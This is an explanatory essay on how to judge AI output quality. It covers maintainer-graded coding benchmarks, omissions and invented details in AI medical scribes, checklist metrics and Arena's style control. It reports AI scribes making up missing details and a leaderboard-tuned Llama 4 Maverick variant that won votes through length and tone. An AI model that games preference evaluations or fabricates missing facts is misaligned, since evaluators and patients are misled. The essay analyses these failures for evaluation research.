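Open-source software has a more direct test of whether an output is usable. A maintainer, who is responsible for a project's code, either merges a proposed change into the project or rejects it. Many coding benchmarks count any change that passes automatic tests as a success. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that models with high scores on such benchmarks often produced changes that human maintainers would not accept.

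Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark with maintainers from 36 open-source projects. The maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spent more than 40 hours on each task and defined what they would be willing to merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent receives a copy of the project and one issue to fix, then works without help.

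To meet the maintainers' criteria, a change has to work, leave existing features intact, follow the project's conventions and avoid touching unrelated files. The agent usually has to write tests as well, which the graders run on the original, faulty code. The tests should fail there, because a test that passes on faulty code has not detected the fault. A change that misses any criterion the maintainer considers essential scores zero.

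One of the tasks shows how working code can be unacceptable. The maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the program's error output. Users would notice no difference, because the function currently sends its text to the same place. But if a maintainer later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line would be saved. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a reason to reject Claude's code.

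A maintainer could probably fix those lines in a few minutes and then use the change, but FrontierCode gives it the same zero as a change that doesn't work at all. This scoring makes sense for a company that wants agents to work without supervision, but it understates how much of the work is usable for a programmer who reads and edits everything the agent writes.

To check that the criteria were fair, each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution. The author also wrote a valid solution that differed from the official one, to see whether the grading would wrongly reject it. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether other programmers would agree with the maintainers.

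Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of FrontierCode in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than version 1.1's, and its tasks have 43% more essential criteria. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the agent should fix both.

Scores fell by very different amounts on the newer version, which has larger tasks and more demanding criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, while Grok 4.7 went from 47.6% to 28.6%, so the gap between them grew from 7.0 to 16.9 percentage points. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

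A change can meet all the essential criteria and still lose points on others, such as readability. The share of Fable 5.2's changes that meet the essential criteria is therefore at least 49.1%, and probably higher. The share that maintainers would merge is not necessarily 49.1%.

The standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found unusual cases that the merged code handled badly, and one automated audit revealed a security vulnerability in a project's merged code. Cognition has good reason to demand better, particularly for security work, but a model that fails this test may still write code that real projects would accept.

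### Work that clients and colleagues receive

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar test to freelance projects, including design and animation. When it appeared in 2025, the best agent's work would have satisfied a reasonable client on only 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.1 had already matched or beaten professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks, but the two results are compatible because they cover different kinds of work. Agents have since improved, and Mowshowitz considered Fable 5.2's gain on the Index large enough to show that it could do jobs that AI previously could not.

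The Index gives no credit for incomplete work, even if somebody else could finish it. That suits clients who hire a freelancer because they lack the skills to do the job themselves. A client who can't edit an animation has little use for one that is 90% complete, though an animator might finish it in an afternoon.

An unfinished output often reaches a coworker who did not ask for it. Researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp call AI-generated work "workslop" when it looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025) reports their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees. About 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with.

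In such cases, one person saves time and another loses it. A lawyer who forwards output B without reading it appears to have saved 40 minutes. The sales director then spends hours sorting out the invalid notice, and nobody subtracts those hours from the lawyer's saving.

The survey is weak evidence about how often this happens. Respondents had to remember incidents and estimate the time, and they could not always know whether a colleague had used AI. Good AI-assisted work may have gone unnoticed, because a recipient has no reason to wonder how a colleague produced a clear, accurate report. The survey did not measure how much time the senders saved or how much careless work people had received before AI, so it cannot show whether companies lost time overall. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in workplace problems because it sells services to employers.

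## When an output contains enough information

A lawyer can fix output B in two minutes by adding a sentence about registered post, but only if they notice it's missing. Without that sentence, the note doesn't give the sales director enough information for the next step.

The same note can be sufficient for one person and not for another. The sales director needs the notice period and the delivery method to send a valid notice, but not the history of the amendment. A lawyer who may have to defend the advice later would want to know which document changed the period. Sufficiency also depends on the sources. A model that received only the original contract could not have found the 60-day period.

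In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to chatbots' answers to medical questions. They call an answer incomplete if an omission could lead the patient to make an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. A short answer can therefore be complete, because a missing fact counts only if it could change what the reader does.

### Four failures

An output can be insufficient in four ways:

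- An omission is a needed fact that the output leaves out. Output B does not mention registered post.
- An error is a statement that the sources contradict. Output A gives the notice period as 90 days.
- An unsupported addition is a statement with no basis in the sources. Output A would contain one if it told the director to give the supplier a reason for leaving, which the contract does not require.
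- Excess is material that hides what the reader needs, even if all of it is true. Output A is three pages long, so the director may never reach the part about notice.

Reviewers can find errors and unsupported additions by checking statements in the output against the sources. To find omissions, they have to start from the sources, decide what matters and then look for it in the output. To judge whether the output includes too much, they have to know who will read it.

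Leaving out a detail can also make an output inaccurate. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined notes by AI scribes, programs that turn a medical consultation into a written record. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The scribe left out the number of tablets and wrote "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the prescribed maximum.

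A long output can still be incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a small 2026 study, found that AI summaries of patients' records were not thorough enough in 45% of cases, and that wordiness and repetition also made them less useful.

### Why people overlook omissions

A voter who doubts the 90 days in output A can look up the period in the contract. Output B omits the delivery method, and a voter can notice this only if they already know that the method matters or read the contract closely enough to find out. DeLucia and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but omits a dangerous interaction with another drug. The patient has no sign that anything is missing, and so no reason to look elsewhere.

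Seeing two answers side by side can help a voter notice an omission they would miss in a single answer. If one note mentions registered post and the other doesn't, the voter may wonder whether it matters and check. But if both notes leave it out, the comparison won't reveal the omission, and the voter will choose for some other reason. The winner's score then rises even though its note would produce an invalid notice.

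Experts also miss flaws in plausible drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors or omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the flaws, and 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

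The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that people are worse at finding omissions, though with only four flawed drafts it could not have detected a small difference. Medical training was not enough to make people notice either kind of flaw, and visitors to Arena usually have less training and less at stake.

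Automated judges are particularly weak at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the scribe study, tested judges on 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was sound, and the other had a single flaw. A judge's score was the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed note lower, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the judges scored 79% to 94% when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

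Rewording the instructions or taking several votes did not make the judges useful for finding omissions in single notes. The judges did better when they listed the facts in the consultation and looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the sound ones, a clear improvement that still missed most of the flawed notes. The researchers work for Composo, which uses automated judges in its evaluation product, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate the judges' weakness, though they may have one to promote a remedy.

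### Measuring coverage and precision

Graders find it hard to judge whether an output is missing anything. They can easily check for a specific item, such as a mention of registered post in a note, but somebody has to know that the item belongs on the grader's checklist.

Suppose the lawyer lists three things the director needs to know: the company can end the contract early, it must give 60 days' notice, and it must send the notice by registered post. Suppose also that output A covers all three topics but gets the notice period wrong. We can measure the output's coverage and its precision. Coverage is the share of required items that the output addresses, correctly or not. Precision is the share of items stated in the output that are correct.

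| Output | Required items present | Coverage | Stated items correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 100% | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| B | 2 of 3 | 67% | 2 of 2 | 100% |

A has higher coverage but lower precision than B. If A also included an invented duty to give reasons, its coverage would stay at 100%, but its precision would fall to two out of four, or 50%.

Evaluators often combine precision with recall, which here is the share of required items that the output gives correctly. Both notes have a recall of two thirds. The usual combination is the F1 score:

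F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A scores 67% and B scores 80%. B scores higher because everything it says is true, but the director still could not use it to send a valid notice.

Improving either precision or recall can make the other worse. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same patient messages. Recall was the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained, and precision was the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. With minimal instructions, three small models averaged 26% recall and 7% precision on one set of real messages. After the models were trained on 144,000 past exchanges, precision rose to 15% but recall fell to 16%, so a clinician would have less to delete but more to add.

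These scores are very low partly because the method compares each draft with one clinician's reply, and another clinician might have answered differently. Larger models may also do better. Even so, Dartmouth's account of the research, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), warns that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

### ExpertLongBench and CLEAR

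*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists to grade long professional documents. The benchmark has 1,050 samples from 11 tasks in nine fields, including medicine, finance and chemistry. The two legal tasks are summarising a court case from its many filings and writing the statement of facts for a legal brief.

Their grading method, CLEAR, has four steps:

1. Experts design or approve a rubric of the information that a document of this type needs. The rubric for case summaries has about 26 items, such as the legal basis of the claim and the remedy that the claimant wants. It took more than ten hours of expert work.
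2. A language model reads a reference document by a human expert and extracts what it contains on each item, or marks the item as absent.
3. Another language model does the same for the output under test.
4. An automated judge compares the two extracts item by item.

CLEAR's definitions of precision and recall are stricter than those in the worked example. An item counts towards recall if the output contains everything the reference has on it, and towards precision if the reference contains everything the output has on it. Suppose the item is how to give notice, and the reference has "60 days, by registered post". An output with only "60 days" passes on precision but fails on recall. An output with both details and the supplier's correct postal address passes on recall but fails on precision, because the reference does not include the address.

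The best of the 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 26.8%, and no model reached 8% on the statements of facts. Newer models have replaced all of them, so these scores don't show what a buyer would get today. A more lasting result is that models could cover more than 67% of the checklist items while getting much of the material wrong. A hurried reader who checks that every expected topic appears would probably accept such a document.

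In one task, models summarized companies' environmental and social reports, and outputs that covered more items tended to have lower F1 scores. Ruan and colleagues think the models could not identify which information mattered most to the reader.

CLEAR can miss failures. It extracts only what corresponds to the rubric, so three pages of padding or an invented claim on another topic may not affect the score. It also counts each item equally, although a wrong deadline can do much more harm than a missing filing date.

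The method also relies on the human reference being right. In their study of automated judges, Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. The standard was strict, since a good clinician may leave out some of what a patient mentions. But a model can lose points for correctly reporting a fact that is missing from the reference.

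### An earlier test of professional writing

Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues collected 519 writing tasks from 266 experts in 25 fields for *DOLOMITES*, which preceded ExpertLongBench. For each task, the expert explained what a colleague would start with, what they should produce and how to do the work. A language model then drafted examples of the tasks, and the experts corrected them to create 1,857 examples for testing other models.

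The corrections show that a document can have the right structure but too little information. The drafts already contained about 93% of the required sections. Malaviya and colleagues examined 100 corrected examples and found that the experts had added facts to 88 and deleted facts from 20. The corrected versions were about 50% longer than the drafts.

Longer outputs were not always better, however. In the weakest outputs from three leading models of the time, the researchers found missing information and a lack of technical depth, but also filler and definitions of terms the reader would already know. Like ExpertLongBench, DOLOMITES has one reference answer for each example, so a good document that takes another approach can score too low.

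### How often AI leaves things out

Most of the recent evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where a transcript or a patient's record shows what a document could have included. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own appointments. They found omissions in 18% of the notes and made-up information in 11.5%.

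The inventions were more often judged dangerous than the omissions. Physicians rated 9 of the 41 inventions as a potentially serious risk to the patient if left uncorrected, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. These numbers are small, and the physicians had volunteered to try the scribe. But they usually reviewed a note within a day of the appointment, so they were much better placed to notice a gap than someone who had not been in the room.

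Physicians in another hospital system gave feedback on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, counted 46 comments about missing information, 17 about irrelevant information, 6 about length and 5 about false information. The tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could read only a few notes at once, which probably caused some of the gaps. It also missed facts in notes it had read, such as a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant.

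A more recent model also left things out. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise 25 hospital stays. To find candidate omissions, they trained a separate program on 5,000 past stays to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. An automated judge then checked whether the AI summary covered the highest-ranked sentences. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged which sentences were important instead.

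The program can find only the kinds of omission it learned from past summaries. If clinicians habitually leave out something that patients need, it will learn to leave that out too. Reviewers may also disagree about what is missing. In DeLucia and colleagues' study, when an automated judge and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases.

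Omissions are sometimes less common than wrong statements or additions. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Their categories closely match the four failures above. Wrong statements made up 33.5% of the findings, additions 29.3%, omissions 23.1% and irrelevant or misplaced text 7.4%, with the rest unclassified. In earlier audits by other teams, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors.

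Much of that difference may come from how reviewers count. Fox and colleagues told two AI reviewers to reject a suspected failure whenever they could reasonably defend the note. In a sample of the suspected failures, reviewers confirmed 9.3% under this instruction and 79.0% under a more lenient one. Two clinicians who checked some of the results upheld almost all the confirmed failures, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones they saw to be real. Because the researchers had chosen those 13 from the more important rejections, this result does not show how many real failures the strict standard discarded overall. When Fox and colleagues counted notes instead of errors, 15.4% contained an omission, close to the 18% in Taylor and colleagues' pilot.

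The type of document matters too. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that could see medicine packets as well as hear the conversation. In simulated medication histories, it got 36 of 2,160 pieces of information wrong and left out 10. A medication history has predictable entries, such as each drug's name and strength, which may make gaps easier to avoid than in a free-form summary.

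### Specialists and beginners

A checklist written for one reader can be wrong for another. Kahl and colleagues think that some of the omissions in their study occurred because the tool used the same instructions for emergency and primary care physicians, who look for different things in a patient's history. The legal case summary in ExpertLongBench is meant for lawyers, policymakers and the general public. A lawyer needs the precise legal basis of the claim and can do without an explanation of what an injunction is, while a member of the public may need the explanation but not the precise legal basis.

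An evaluator can deal with this by naming the reader in the brief and writing the checklist for that person. For the sales director, the list might require an explanation of registered post but not the clause number. If the same output were for a lawyer, the evaluator would need a new list, even though the facts are the same.

Some readers also need information that a professional would not think to include. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* (2026) compared AI summaries with human-written ones that were supposed to include patients' values and personal circumstances, and found that the human versions were notably better at this. A summary may give a surgeon all the medical facts they need without mentioning that the patient cares most about being able to keep looking after a relative.

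### When the brief is incomplete

Suppose the lawyer forgets to attach the amendment. A model that answers "90 days" has reported its source correctly, but the director will get the wrong notice period. A better note would give 90 days as the period in the attached contract and include a question about whether the parties have changed it since. If the director has to act that day, they could safely give 90 days' notice, which is enough under either version, while the lawyer checks for an amendment.

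Both notes would fail a checklist that accepts only "60 days." To tell them apart, an evaluator could remove a fact from the brief and credit outputs that flag the omission.

Models seem to be weak at asking for missing information. Seegmiller and colleagues found that they had particular difficulty writing the questions that clinicians ask when a patient's message leaves out something important. AI scribes sometimes made up missing details. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe called them "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in a hospital would often supply the name, but leaving the name blank or asking for it would still have been safer than guessing.

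Sometimes a model cannot detect that its source is incomplete. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), interpreters in simulated appointments left out some of what was said. One AI scribe carried six of the nine omissions into its notes, and another carried seven. An evaluator who compares the note only with the interpreter's words would find nothing wrong, but the physician would be missing part of what the patient had said.

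### Details that mislead a patient

More detail can also make a summary less safe. For example, a patient might leave hospital with a new heart drug and a summary that lists 40 possible side effects in alphabetical order. Every entry is true, but the list may frighten the patient into stopping the drug, or the patient may not see that one of the effects needs urgent treatment. DeLucia and colleagues' test for missing information also works for excess information here, because the question is still whether the patient might make an unsafe decision. The summary could put the urgent effect first and tell the patient where to find the full list, so that the rare effects aren't hidden.

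A fact in the wrong place can be as harmful as a missing one. In another consultation from *One note in three*, the clinician told the patient to make urgent contact if they suddenly gained weight. The scribe's note listed weight gain as a reason to book a routine appointment. A checklist item that required only a mention of weight gain would pass this note, and a patient who followed the note might wait weeks for help. An evaluator could catch the problem by asking somebody with no medical training to read the note and say what they would do if they gained weight overnight.

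## When the style suits the job

A patient may overlook an urgent side effect in the middle of an alphabetical list. Moving it to the top changes only the presentation, but it may also change what the patient does. Critics of preference platforms usually mean something else by style: a layout or tone that wins votes without making the answer any better. Professional documents also have to follow rules about how they look and sound. The word therefore covers three different things:

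- Persuasive presentation sways a voter regardless of the content. Output A's friendly tone and neat formatting may win a vote even though its notice period is wrong.
- Useful presentation helps a reader find, understand or apply the content. If the termination note has "60 days" and "registered post" in bold at the top, the sales director can act on it after a glance.
- Conventions are the rules for a particular kind of document. They include its register (how formal it is), its genre, the organisation's house style and the file format.

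A feature such as bold type can make a weak answer look organised, point a reader to a deadline, or break a house style that doesn't allow it. Stylistic fit depends on whether the presentation is useful and follows conventions, so an evaluator has to know the reader and the document to measure it. Arena has mostly worked instead on stopping persuasive presentation from distorting its ranking.

### How style control works

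In the summer of 2024, Arena's users wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, answered in *Does style matter?* (2024) that length and formatting strongly affected votes. The group also introduced style control, a way to adjust for both.

Arena's ordinary method predicts a vote from the two models' scores alone. Style control adds four measurements of the answers themselves:

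1. For each battle, the software counts the tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), headers, bold phrases and lists in both answers.
2. It turns each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B), and rescales the results so that the four effects can be compared.
3. It fits the models' scores and the four style effects together, looking for the values that best predict the votes.
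4. It ranks the models by their scores and leaves the style effects out.

The prediction is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, each z is one of the rescaled differences, and each γ is the coefficient for that feature. One unit of β equals about 174 points on Arena's scale.

The software uses relative differences in length because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Comparing answers of 520 and 500 tokens gives 0.02, while comparing answers of 40 and 20 tokens gives 0.33. The termination notes are three pages and one page long, so their relative difference is 2/4, or 0.5.

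LMSYS fitted the model in three ways and got these coefficients:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one unit (normally one standard deviation). The longer answer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%. The same advantage in lists gives only 50.8%. Leaving length out of the analysis more than triples the coefficient for lists, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. A coefficient therefore depends on which other features the statistical model includes, and it isn't a pure measure of how much voters like a feature.

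Suppose also that model X's answers are always one unit longer than model Y's, and X wins 60% of their battles. Without style control, X leads by 70 points. Style control attributes part of this lead to length, leaving 27 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of battles. The effect of length can't be estimated from these two models' battles alone, since X's answer is always longer by the same amount. The estimate has to come from battles with other differences in length.

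### How the ranking moved

Style control lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th overall and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while ChatGPT-4o stayed first. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B had also risen substantially, but the model ranked sixth both before and after in LMSYS's own table. It gained one place on hard prompts.

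The adjustment estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. It doesn't show whether voters were wrong to prefer the longer answer. LMSYS gave the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and better. In a battle between output B and a corrected version with an added sentence about registered post, style control would attribute a little of the corrected note's advantage to its length, even though the added sentence is what makes the note usable.

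*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a preference platform backed by the French government. It raised the same objection, that Arena's study could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. Its data covered 116 models, so the researchers could separate the habits of particular models from differences between answers by the same model. This helps because a strong model that writes long answers can make length look more persuasive than it is.

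Similar effects appear on other platforms. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. Users also tended to prefer answers that loaded slowly, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful work.

Scale AI's results also include a case where style control is clearly useful. OpenAI's o3 often returned text without formatting codes, which Scale AI showed to users unchanged. When the researchers adjusted for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth to fifth. A company could probably fix this with one line of instructions, so the missing formatting would be a poor reason to reject the model.

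Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 Arena battles from 11 features of the text, such as word count and bold type, without using its meaning. Given one winning and one losing answer chosen at random, this method rated the winner higher 65.6% of the time. Between models with similar overall win rates, the figure was 58.5%, compared with 53% for a prediction based on which models were competing. Because 58.5% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give, it only weakly supports Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched. Two models with the same overall win rate can also give answers of very different quality to a particular prompt, and the better answer may be the better organised one.

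### Tone, emojis and the default ranking

Arena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emotional tone in April 2025. It used a language model to sort answers into five tones from "very negative" to "very positive", and it also counted emojis. Grok-3 and the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had submitted fell in the ranking after the adjustment, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. For emojis it was −0.004, practically zero, which doesn't support the common belief that adding emojis wins votes by itself. Emojis may still help an answer seem enthusiastic, in which case the coefficients for tone would include that effect.

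In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These figures partly reflect quality. Arena's example of a negative answer scolds the user for how they worded a puzzle and then gets the puzzle wrong. Its neutral example fails to write the sentence the user asked for. Voters could reasonably reject both without caring about tone.

Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is because some users write prompts such as "Roast me" and reward models that comply.

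In April 2025, style control was still a separate column beside the ordinary rank, as a table reproduced by Willison shows. The style-controlled ranking is now the default view of the text leaderboard, according to the model-tracking site LLM Reference. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without the adjustment. MedArena, a preference platform for clinicians, also has a style-adjusted ranking.

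The same technique can correct for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, Arena added two terms for the battles it creates from single-model chats. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left. The other corrects for the advantage models have when earlier answers in the conversation came from the same company.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised for human preference reached second place on Arena. The publicly downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to the software engineer Goedecke in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* Goedecke described the experimental version's answers as very long and full of emojis.

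Arena criticised Meta and tightened its policy. It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site, according to the statement that Willison reproduced. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in an interview quoted by Willison that tuning a version that could rank near the top had been "relatively easy", and that the released model had no such tuning.

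Two versions of one model ranked 30 places apart, which is strong evidence that a developer can gain a great deal by tuning a model to the preferences of Arena's voters. It is less clear how much of the gain came from style, because the tuning may also have improved the content of the answers. The experimental version fell in the rankings under sentiment control, which suggests that presentation accounted for some of the gain. Emojis had almost no effect of their own, so length and an enthusiastic tone are more likely causes.

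Buyers who chose Maverick because it ranked second, then downloaded it, got a different model that ranked 32nd.

### Surge AI's reading of 500 votes

Surge AI made the much broader accusation that Arena voters skim for two seconds and reward length, formatting and emojis over accuracy. Its staff examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells expert evaluation to AI developers, so it stands to gain if they lose confidence in crowd votes.

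In one of its two examples, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer correctly said that they differ. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a baker who trusted the winning answer could end up with nearly twice as much batter as the pan should hold. In the other, voters preferred an answer that placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

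The examples show that voters sometimes reward mistakes. Readers can't judge how often, because Surge doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or what criteria they used. It also doesn't say whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, how often two reviewers agreed, or how they treated ties. It gives no data for the two-second figure either.

The 52% figure is hard to interpret without these details. If every vote had a winner and Surge's reviewers were always right, the voters' accuracy would be indistinguishable from chance, since a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of around four percentage points. But random votes couldn't produce a stable ranking, and voters in Jung and colleagues' study of mathematical battles did much better than chance at picking correct answers. Surge may have selected unusual votes, or counted a disagreement whenever a voter picked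 a winner between two answers that its reviewers considered equally good.

Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, so Surge's further claim that Arena has no quality control is too strong, at least now. The filter should catch people who vote at random, but it doesn't check whether an ordinary voter has picked an answer with a factual mistake.

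### A checklist and a condolence letter

Even if Arena could measure the average effect of style perfectly, subtracting it wouldn't show which model writes in a suitable style, because the same feature can help one document and spoil another. For example, bullet points suit a packing list but would be painful to read in a condolence letter.

In an invented example, half of the prompts ask for checklists and half for condolence letters. A checklist with bullets beats an equally good one without them 70% of the time, but a letter with bullets wins only 30% of the time. Of three otherwise identical models, X always uses bullets, Y never does, and Z uses them only for checklists.

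Z beats X in 50% of battles over checklists, where both use bullets, and in 70% of battles over letters, for 60% overall. Z also beats Y 60% of the time, because it wins more often on checklists. The average effect of bullets across all battles is zero, so style control does not change the scores, and Z leads by 70 points with or without it.

Voters rewarded Z for using the right format, but the ranking doesn't show that. A model with X's layout and more accurate content could have the same lead, and someone who needs condolence letters would want to know which of the two they were getting.

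The adjustment can also go in the wrong direction. If 80% of the prompts ask for checklists, an answer with bullets beats one without them 62% of the time on average. Style control then treats bullets as an advantage in every battle, even those over condolence letters. When X's bulleted letter loses to Y's plain one, style control counts the loss as happening despite a helpful format and lowers X's score as if its wording had been worse.

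Style-controlled scores are most useful to people who will replace the model's formatting anyway, such as a company whose software puts the text into a fixed template. Someone who will send the answer as it is needs to know whether the model chooses the right format, which an average score doesn't show.

Arena has found that style's effects on votes vary. In August 2025, it made the ordinary Bradley-Terry score the default for its search ranking because style affected votes differently there than in normal chat. That summer, Arena also broke down its style coefficients by type of prompt and found that the overall coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time. It could fit a separate set of coefficients for every category, but even a narrow category like "Legal" includes documents as different as a formal notice to a supplier and a reassuring email to a nervous client.

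### Voters as judges of their own style

Arena's defenders can reply that voters already consider whether a style suits their prompt. Someone who asks for a condolence letter can see that bullet points are wrong for it and vote for the other answer. The success of harsh answers to "Roast me" supports this view, since the same tone would probably lose in a reply to a tax question.

*Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web, relies on voters knowing the intention behind their own prompts. It treats the winning answer as the one that better suits the user, without assuming that it is correct. An outside expert who didn't know that the user wanted to read an answer aloud at a birthday party might mark it down for being too casual.

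Rewarding style is reasonable when the voter is also the reader. If someone wants an explanation of inflation for their own use, an answer they find clear and pleasant has largely served its purpose. Style control can therefore remove something worth keeping. If people find headers helpful in long answers, their preference is a reason to use them.

The defence is weaker when somebody else will read the output. The lawyer asks for the termination note, but the sales director has to use it. A voter may like a moving, elaborate condolence letter that the widow would find intrusive. Many voters are also testing the models and have no recipient in mind, so they can judge whether a letter sounds like a condolence letter but not whether it suits a particular family.

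Voters also can't reward a convention they don't know about. Suppose a law firm's style guide requires dates in the form "5 December 2026" and forbids bold type in letters. A voter who has never seen the guide may choose the letter that breaks both rules because it looks clearer. Even a lawyer from the firm may not bother to check the letters against the guide, since the vote won't affect the letter.

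### What professional writers think of model prose

Professional writers can disagree sharply with other readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 people with training from creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of human and AI excerpts, making 10,920 judgements in total. When the AI text came from models given only instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human text. The odds ratio was 0.13 for writing quality and 0.16 for how well the excerpt matched the intended style, where 1 would mean no preference and lower figures favour the human text.

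The general readers preferred the AI text for quality (odds ratio 1.82), choosing it in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. They had no significant preference on how well the text matched the style. A crowd vote on these excerpts would therefore have favored the AI text, while a panel of trained writers would have strongly favored the human text.

The trained writers' verdict did not apply to every kind of AI writing. According to the study's title, readers preferred the output of models trained on copyrighted books to the work of expert human writers. A buyer shouldn't assume that a professional will always dislike a model's prose, or that a model's default style is the best it can produce.

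*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a related study with 28 expert writers and 131 other readers, shows how to separate quality from fit. To judge quality, readers saw a human and an AI excerpt with the same content. To judge style, they also saw an original passage by the author both excerpts were meant to imitate. The researchers never told them which excerpt came from a model. An Arena voter sees no such reference passage, and so can easily pick the response they like better over the one closer to the target style.

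The experts in that study had also written the human excerpts. They never judged their own, but they may have favoured the kind of writing their courses had taught them. Both studies concern literary writing, so they are a poor guide to whether an accountant would accept a model's report. They do show that popularity among general readers is weak evidence of how a specialist will react.

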